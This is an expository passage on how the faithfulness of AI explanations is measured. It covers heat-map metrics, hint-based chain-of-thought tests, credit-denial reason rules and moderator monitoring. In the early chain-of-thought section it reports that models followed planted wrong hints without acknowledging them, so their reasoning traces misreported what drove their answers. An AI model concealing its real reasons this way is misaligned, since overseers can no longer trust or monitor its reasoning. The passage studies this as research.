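Results also depend on the method used to decide whether a trace acknowledges using a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4 percent as faithful. The figure rose to 82.6 percent when a panel of language models also examined the traces that the search had not counted as faithful, and it was 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every trace. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by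 the third.

The largest gap was for hints in which someone suggested an answer. The second method counted 97.3 percent of these traces as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 percent. A trace can mention a professor's suggestion in passing and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, and the methods differ on whether such a trace is faithful. This makes it risky to compare Young's percentages with the earlier 25 and 39 percent.

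Newer models still follow hints without disclosing it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on science questions that each model could usually answer. As a simple hint, they placed a wrong answer in the text around each question. Every model chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. The share of questions on which a model followed the hint without disclosing it was 3 to 38 percentage points higher than the share on which it chose the same answer with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference.

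Complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. With these hints, the rate at which most models followed a hint without disclosing it fell close to the no-hint rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed them. These results may be partly because some models can't do the calculation without writing it in their trace. But that isn't the whole explanation, because models also tended to write out hints they could have decoded silently.

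The test is informative only when the model uses the hint, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its recent models did so too rarely for the test to be meaningful. Dhoot and colleagues show that simple hints still work to some extent, but the concern is reasonable. If a model follows a hint on 3 percent of 500 questions, the researcher has only 15 traces to examine. If about half of those traces acknowledge the hint, the margin of error on that rate is roughly 25 percentage points. The model was probably also unusually unsure on those 15 questions, so even an exact rate might not apply to its other answers.

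How often models follow hints also depends on the subject. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that in a medical test, ChatGPT followed wrong hints 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in about half of the cases.

### Models with a known basis for their decisions

With a hint, the researcher knows one thing that influenced the answer. They can learn more by designing the task or training the model so that they know what the answer must depend on, and then check whether an explanation matches.

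Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of heat map by giving language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, it must have used the passage, so a faithful heat map should mark the passage, and "Ankara" in particular. Two widely used kinds, one based on gradients and the other on the model's attention weights, did this poorly in most cases. All four did worse with longer passages. When there were two passages, two kinds tended to favor the later one and the other two the earlier one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that highlights can score well on the usual faithfulness measures and still be poor indicators of what the model took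 from a passage.

The planted rules in *Pando* allow the same kind of check. Zhong and colleagues gave each method's output to the AI investigator and also compared it directly with the rules. They measured how often a method gave a higher score to a fact in the rule than to one outside it; guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was above 0.79 for two gradient-based methods, but about 0.50 for methods that break internal activity into recognizable features. Misunderstanding therefore cannot fully explain why the investigator did not benefit from the feature-based methods.

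Tests that use known rules also have limits. *Pando* used a model with two billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its prompts listed every fact that could matter under a separate label. The known rule shows which facts affect the decision, but not how the network combines them internally. A method that fails under these favorable conditions will probably fail elsewhere, but one that succeeds may still fail on a larger model whose behavior came from ordinary training.

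Researchers can also grade the tests themselves, using cases where the basis for a model's answer is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) changed the facts that models drew on, so that an explanation citing the new fact was faithful and one citing the old fact was not. A good test should score the first explanation higher. Choosing at random would be right half the time, and no test beat that rate across all the models and tasks. One test cuts a reasoning trace short and checks whether the answer changes. The cut can leave an incomplete or nonsensical sentence, so this test has the same weakness as deleting words from a message.

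### Why direct tests disagree

Some disagreement between tests would remain even if researchers could run each one perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common measures (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity) by constructing a case in which a different explanation scores best on each. Infidelity applies to heat maps that give each word a number. It is the average squared error when those numbers are used to predict how much the model's score will fall if words are removed.

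Their example has four features, which can stand for the four words of a short message. The classifier's score is 1.00 with all four. Removing only the first word lowers it by 0.60, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Two words on their own score as follows:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| First and second | 0.05 |
| Second and third | 0.35 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 |
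| First and fourth | 0.25 |

Suppose three heat maps each score the four words and highlight the two with the highest scores. Heat map A gives the words 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which exactly matches the effect of removing each one. B gives them 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and C gives them 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15.

| Heat map | Words highlighted | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
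|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and second | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | Second and third | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | Third and fourth | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

For example, C's comprehensiveness is 0.95 because deleting the third and fourth words leaves the first and second, which score only 0.05. A is the best heat map by infidelity and the worst by the other two measures. B is the best by sufficiency, and C is the best by comprehensiveness. The measures disagree even though the classifier behaves normally, in that adding a word never lowers its score. They disagree because they test different combinations of words, and the first word matters a great deal when the other three are present but adds almost nothing to the second word alone.

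Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a heat map doesn't specify which facts about the model it has to get right. If it highlights four words in red, that could mean that the classifier needed those words, that they were enough for its answer, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. Before a test can give a definite result, someone has to choose one of these meanings, decide which changed inputs count, and decide how to combine the results from those inputs.

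The explanation's purpose can guide these choices. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. That letter would accurately reflect how the method divided the points, but it would be a poor guide to what the applicant should fix, because correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. The applicant would also have no reason to check the figure for credit use, even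 if it were wrong.

This account covers highlights and importance scores tested through a model's outputs. It leaves open whether a faithful explanation must also match the model's internal steps. It may fit written explanations less well, since a sentence such as "I flagged this because of the slur" is more definite than a word highlighted in red. It also doesn't imply that all tests are equally good. If the highlights are meant to mark the words the classifier needed, heat map C is better than A. A test that mostly measures how a classifier reacts to broken sentences is a poor one whatever the highlights are meant to show.

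### Why disagreement does not validate user performance

Each of the three tests measures a different fact about the classifier. User performance doesn't measure such a fact, even when the three tests conflict. If moderators make the best decisions with heat map B, that doesn't favor sufficiency over the other measures, because a different classifier with the same flags could give B a very different sufficiency score without changing the moderators' decisions.

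If all the direct tests of an explanation were unreliable, nobody would know how faithful it was. Defenders of user studies are right that a direct test that ranks explanations no better than chance is less informative than a careful task in which people predict the model's outputs. But such a task is informative because the researcher runs the model on changed inputs to find the right answers, and a study of whether people make better decisions omits that step.

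In practice, people's approval of explanations and a model's task performance can also change without a matching change in direct measures of faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training models not to rely on planted shortcuts. One method made models more robust when the shortcut changed but lowered the measured faithfulness of their explanations. Training that made explanations more plausible did not improve their faithfulness as consistently.

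### Why one passed test is not enough

An explanation can pass a direct test and still mislead. In the film-review example, highlighting only "disappointed" would get a perfect sufficiency score, because the predictor never received any other word. The test would miss the influence of "Iran" on the selector.

Hint tests are similarly one-sided. They can show that a trace is at least partly unfaithful because it omits a hint the model used, but a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else that influenced the answer.

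Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to score better on one measure of their reasoning traces, then checked their scores on the other measures. Four of the measures alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. Training on one of these four improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. If the measures had nothing in common, about half of the comparisons should have shown an improvement by chance. The measures therefore probably share something, but a better score on one is weak evidence of a better score on another.

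Improvements carried over to other measures more reliably when models were trained on a measure that involves changing the model instead of the trace. This test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. Models trained this way also improved on the other measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. But Sun cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant content also changed the test's scores substantially. A researcher using the test would therefore also need to make the model unlearn something unrelated, and count only the difference between the two effects.

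## Whether usefulness is enough without faithfulness

The head of a moderation team could accept everything so far and still not care whether an explanation is faithful, because the team's job is to classify messages correctly. If an explanation helps moderators do that, the people who write and read the messages benefit, even if the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. With a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, choosing the faithful but odd-looking explanation from the earlier accuracy table over the random heat map would cause 36 more mistakes per hundred messages, and the explanation's faithfulness would not help the people whose messages the team wrongly removed.

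People also rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose a similar approach to AI, in which experts test a system's predictions against known outcomes and certify its performance instead of trying to explain its outputs afterwards. They define reliance as practical dependence based on consistent performance, which doesn't require understanding how the system works. But they still want faithful technical analysis of models to continue separately.

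### Explanations designed to reveal mistakes

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue that explanations should be useful, not just plausible. They criticize the common practice of scoring a heat map by how closely it matches the regions or words a person would mark. A developer who maximizes that score will make the model's wrong answers look as convincing as its right ones. Jin et al. instead propose maximizing the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the correctness of the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this same correlation can make an unfaithful explanation look successful in a user study.

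Jin and colleagues argue that people generally take a good explanation from another person as a sign that the conclusion is true, and that they do the same with AI, where nothing guarantees that this inference is reliable. In earlier tests on two kinds of medical scan, they found no statistical difference in plausibility between heat maps for right and wrong predictions. With another measure, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions, across 16 heat-map methods for brain tumor scans.

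Doctors seem more likely to agree with an AI when its explanation looks plausible. In one study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumors on 25 scans with the help of an AI's prediction and heat map, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgment. The ratings averaged 6.45 when a doctor's final decision matched the AI's prediction and 3.82 when it did not. Plausible maps still seemed to increase agreement after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. But doctors who already agreed with the prediction may have rated the map more highly for that reason.

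Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time, a doctor working alone is right 70 percent of the time, and the doctor follows the AI on some scans and their own judgment on others. If the choice is unrelated to who is right, the doctor's accuracy will be between 70 and 80 percent. To exceed 80 percent, the doctor has to follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues prove that explanations can make this possible only if they tend to be more plausible when the AI is right. This condition is easier to meet when the doctor and the AI are about equally accurate. The proof assumes that people who reject the AI's answer then decide as if they had never seen it, which Jin and colleagues admit is a simplification.

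The random heat map would meet this condition, so the proof doesn't depend on faithfulness. But Jin and colleagues assume in their analysis that explanations are already faithful enough, and they call faithfulness, which they also call truthfulness, a minimal prerequisite for deploying a system safely. They compare an explanation method to a telescope lens, which should show what is there and plays no part in producing it.

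Someone can therefore agree with both papers. Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether better decisions are evidence that an explanation is faithful, while Jin and colleagues ask what else developers should aim for once they have a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg even call the system with the random heat map "concretely useful".

In practice, usefulness and faithfulness can conflict. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the message "Calling refugees vermin is disgusting" because of the word "vermin". Highlighting "vermin" is faithful, but it also looks like a good reason, so a hurried moderator may accept the flag. To make the mistake look suspicious using highlights alone, the developer would have to highlight something the classifier had not relied on. It would be better to leave the highlights as they are and warn the moderator in another way. The developer could show a confidence score,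 although Jin and colleagues worry that a score beside an explanation can overload people. They suggest also showing the model's second most likely answer with its own explanation, to prompt people to think more critically.

### Uses that need a true description

Suppose the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example reads that two missed court dates led a model to predict that a defendant will reoffend. The judge knows that the defendant was in the hospital on both days, and so discounts the prediction. This is sensible if the missed dates produced the high score. But if the defendant's age produced the score, the hospital stay is no reason to discount it. The judge may also make a separate allowance for age, unaware that the score already includes it, and the defense lawyer will waste effort challenging the missed dates instead of the real basis for the score.

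Some of these mistakes would show up in the judge's accuracy, but it can take years to find out whether someone reoffends, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Good average accuracy also does not help a defendant who was given a false reason and so could not contest the true one.

When an American lender refuses credit, the law requires a true account of the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that bars lenders from simply citing their internal policies or a failing score.

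The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the rule, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying the loan. A letter citing credit card debt instead would break the rule, even though it would be more plausible and might help the applicant more if it persuaded them to pay off the debt.

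The reasons a lender must give also depend on how it reached its decision. Some lenders score applications by formula and have an employee review those that pass. The reasons must be factors the formula scored if the application failed at that stage, or factors the employee reviewed if the employee turned it down. Two lenders that refuse the same person could therefore have to give different reasons.

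But the rule requires only limited accuracy. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. It can also choose between methods of selecting the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and another uses the average for all applicants. With these invented numbers, the two methods disagree:

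| | Credit history | Income |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average for applicants who barely passed | 18 | 32 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 36 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's larger shortfall is in income (12 points, versus 8 for credit history). Compared with all applicants, it is in credit history (20 points, versus 16 for income). Both answers accurately describe the scoring system, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' view that someone has to choose what an explanation should be accurate about.

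The CFPB withdrew two circulars on AI on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit refusals based on complex algorithms, and a later circular covered the sample forms that lenders use. The bureau has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, and two organizations sued over those changes in October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). But withdrawing the circulars did not repeal Regulation B, and the official interpretation makes no exception for complicated models.

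*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct any errors. Customers can check every figure without a faithful explanation, but they cannot learn from the data alone which figures mattered or whether correcting one would change the decision.

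To repair a model, engineers also need a true description of at least the part they plan to change, as the removed postcode example showed. Making an explanation's plausibility track the correctness of the model's answer could make repair harder. Suppose a model estimates children's ages from X-rays and is usually right, but only because it recognizes one hospital's tag. An explanation designed to look plausible whenever the answer is right would have to hide the tag, and the engineer would have no reason to suspect a fault until another hospital used the model. An explanation that helps people check individual answers may therefore be useless for finding biases. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by treating bias detection as a separate goal with its own measures.

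### When conditions change

If an explanation is used only to help people make decisions, its past success is good evidence that it will keep helping under the same conditions, but it can stop helping when those conditions change.

Suppose a company tests its highlights on ordinary messages. The classifier is right 80 percent of the time, and moderators accept 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Then a public scandal leads many people to quote slurs in order to condemn them. The classifier flags these messages and highlights the slurs, so its wrong answers become as convincing as its right ones. Later, such messages become so common that the classifier is right only half the time. The accuracy formula gives these results:

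| Situation | Classifier is right | Moderators accept right answers | Moderators accept wrong answers | Moderators decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 80% | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| Wrong answers become as convincing as right ones | 80% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| The classifier also gets worse | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the second situation, moderators do worse than the classifier would alone. They accept 18 wrong answers out of every hundred messages instead of 6, and in the third situation they accept 45. Their accuracy falls from 86 to 50 percent mostly because the highlights no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the highlights still did, moderators would be right 80 percent of the time even with the worse classifier.

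There is some evidence that plausibility changes between settings. Jin and colleagues compared 12 heat-map methods on scans of brain tumors and knee injuries. A method's average plausibility on one task was only moderately correlated with its average on the other. The maps were also less plausible for the knee scans, where the models' accuracy was about 70 percent, compared with 89 percent for the brain scans. This evidence is indirect because the comparison did not test whether plausibility tracked correctness equally well on both tasks.

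A faithful explanation can help people prepare for a change. If the company knows that its classifier reacts to slurs regardless of context, it can predict before any scandal that the classifier will flag people who quote them. The company can't use the random heat map to predict this, however well moderators do with it.

But the moderators' highlights in this example may have been faithful all along. The classifier did rely on the slurs, and the highlights still stopped helping. Jin and colleagues likewise treat making explanations truthful and making them less misleading as separate objectives, and suspect that achieving the first may not achieve the second. Among five methods with similar, relatively high truthfulness, the more plausible ones tended to mislead more often, although five methods are too few to test this properly.

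A company that only wants good decisions could instead keep measuring them. Experts could review a random sample of messages each week and record how often moderators accepted right and wrong answers. With a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, a sample of 50 messages would contain about ten wrong answers. Moderators would accept about three of them before the scandal and nine afterwards. If the company investigated whenever moderators accepted seven or more out of ten, it would have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week and a 99 percent chance of catching the change in the first week after it. Detecting smaller changes would require larger samples. To estimate the 30 percent acceptance rate to within ten points, the experts would need about 80 wrong answers, or 400 messages.

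For this use, monitoring is probably enough, and it is likely easier than showing that the highlights are faithful. The company should still tell moderators what the highlights are for. Jin and colleagues recommend telling users how often explanations mislead, just as developers report a model's error rate.

Monitoring works for moderators because experts can soon find out the right answer and a few weeks of extra mistakes may be tolerable. It works less well for a lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even for moderators, a random sample can miss a fault that affects few messages. If one message in a hundred names a particular religious group, a sample of 400 will contain about four such messages, and moderators could be wrong about all four without noticeably changing the average. The company could review extra messages about that group, but it would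 first need a reason to suspect a problem there. Faithful highlights on the group's name could provide that reason.
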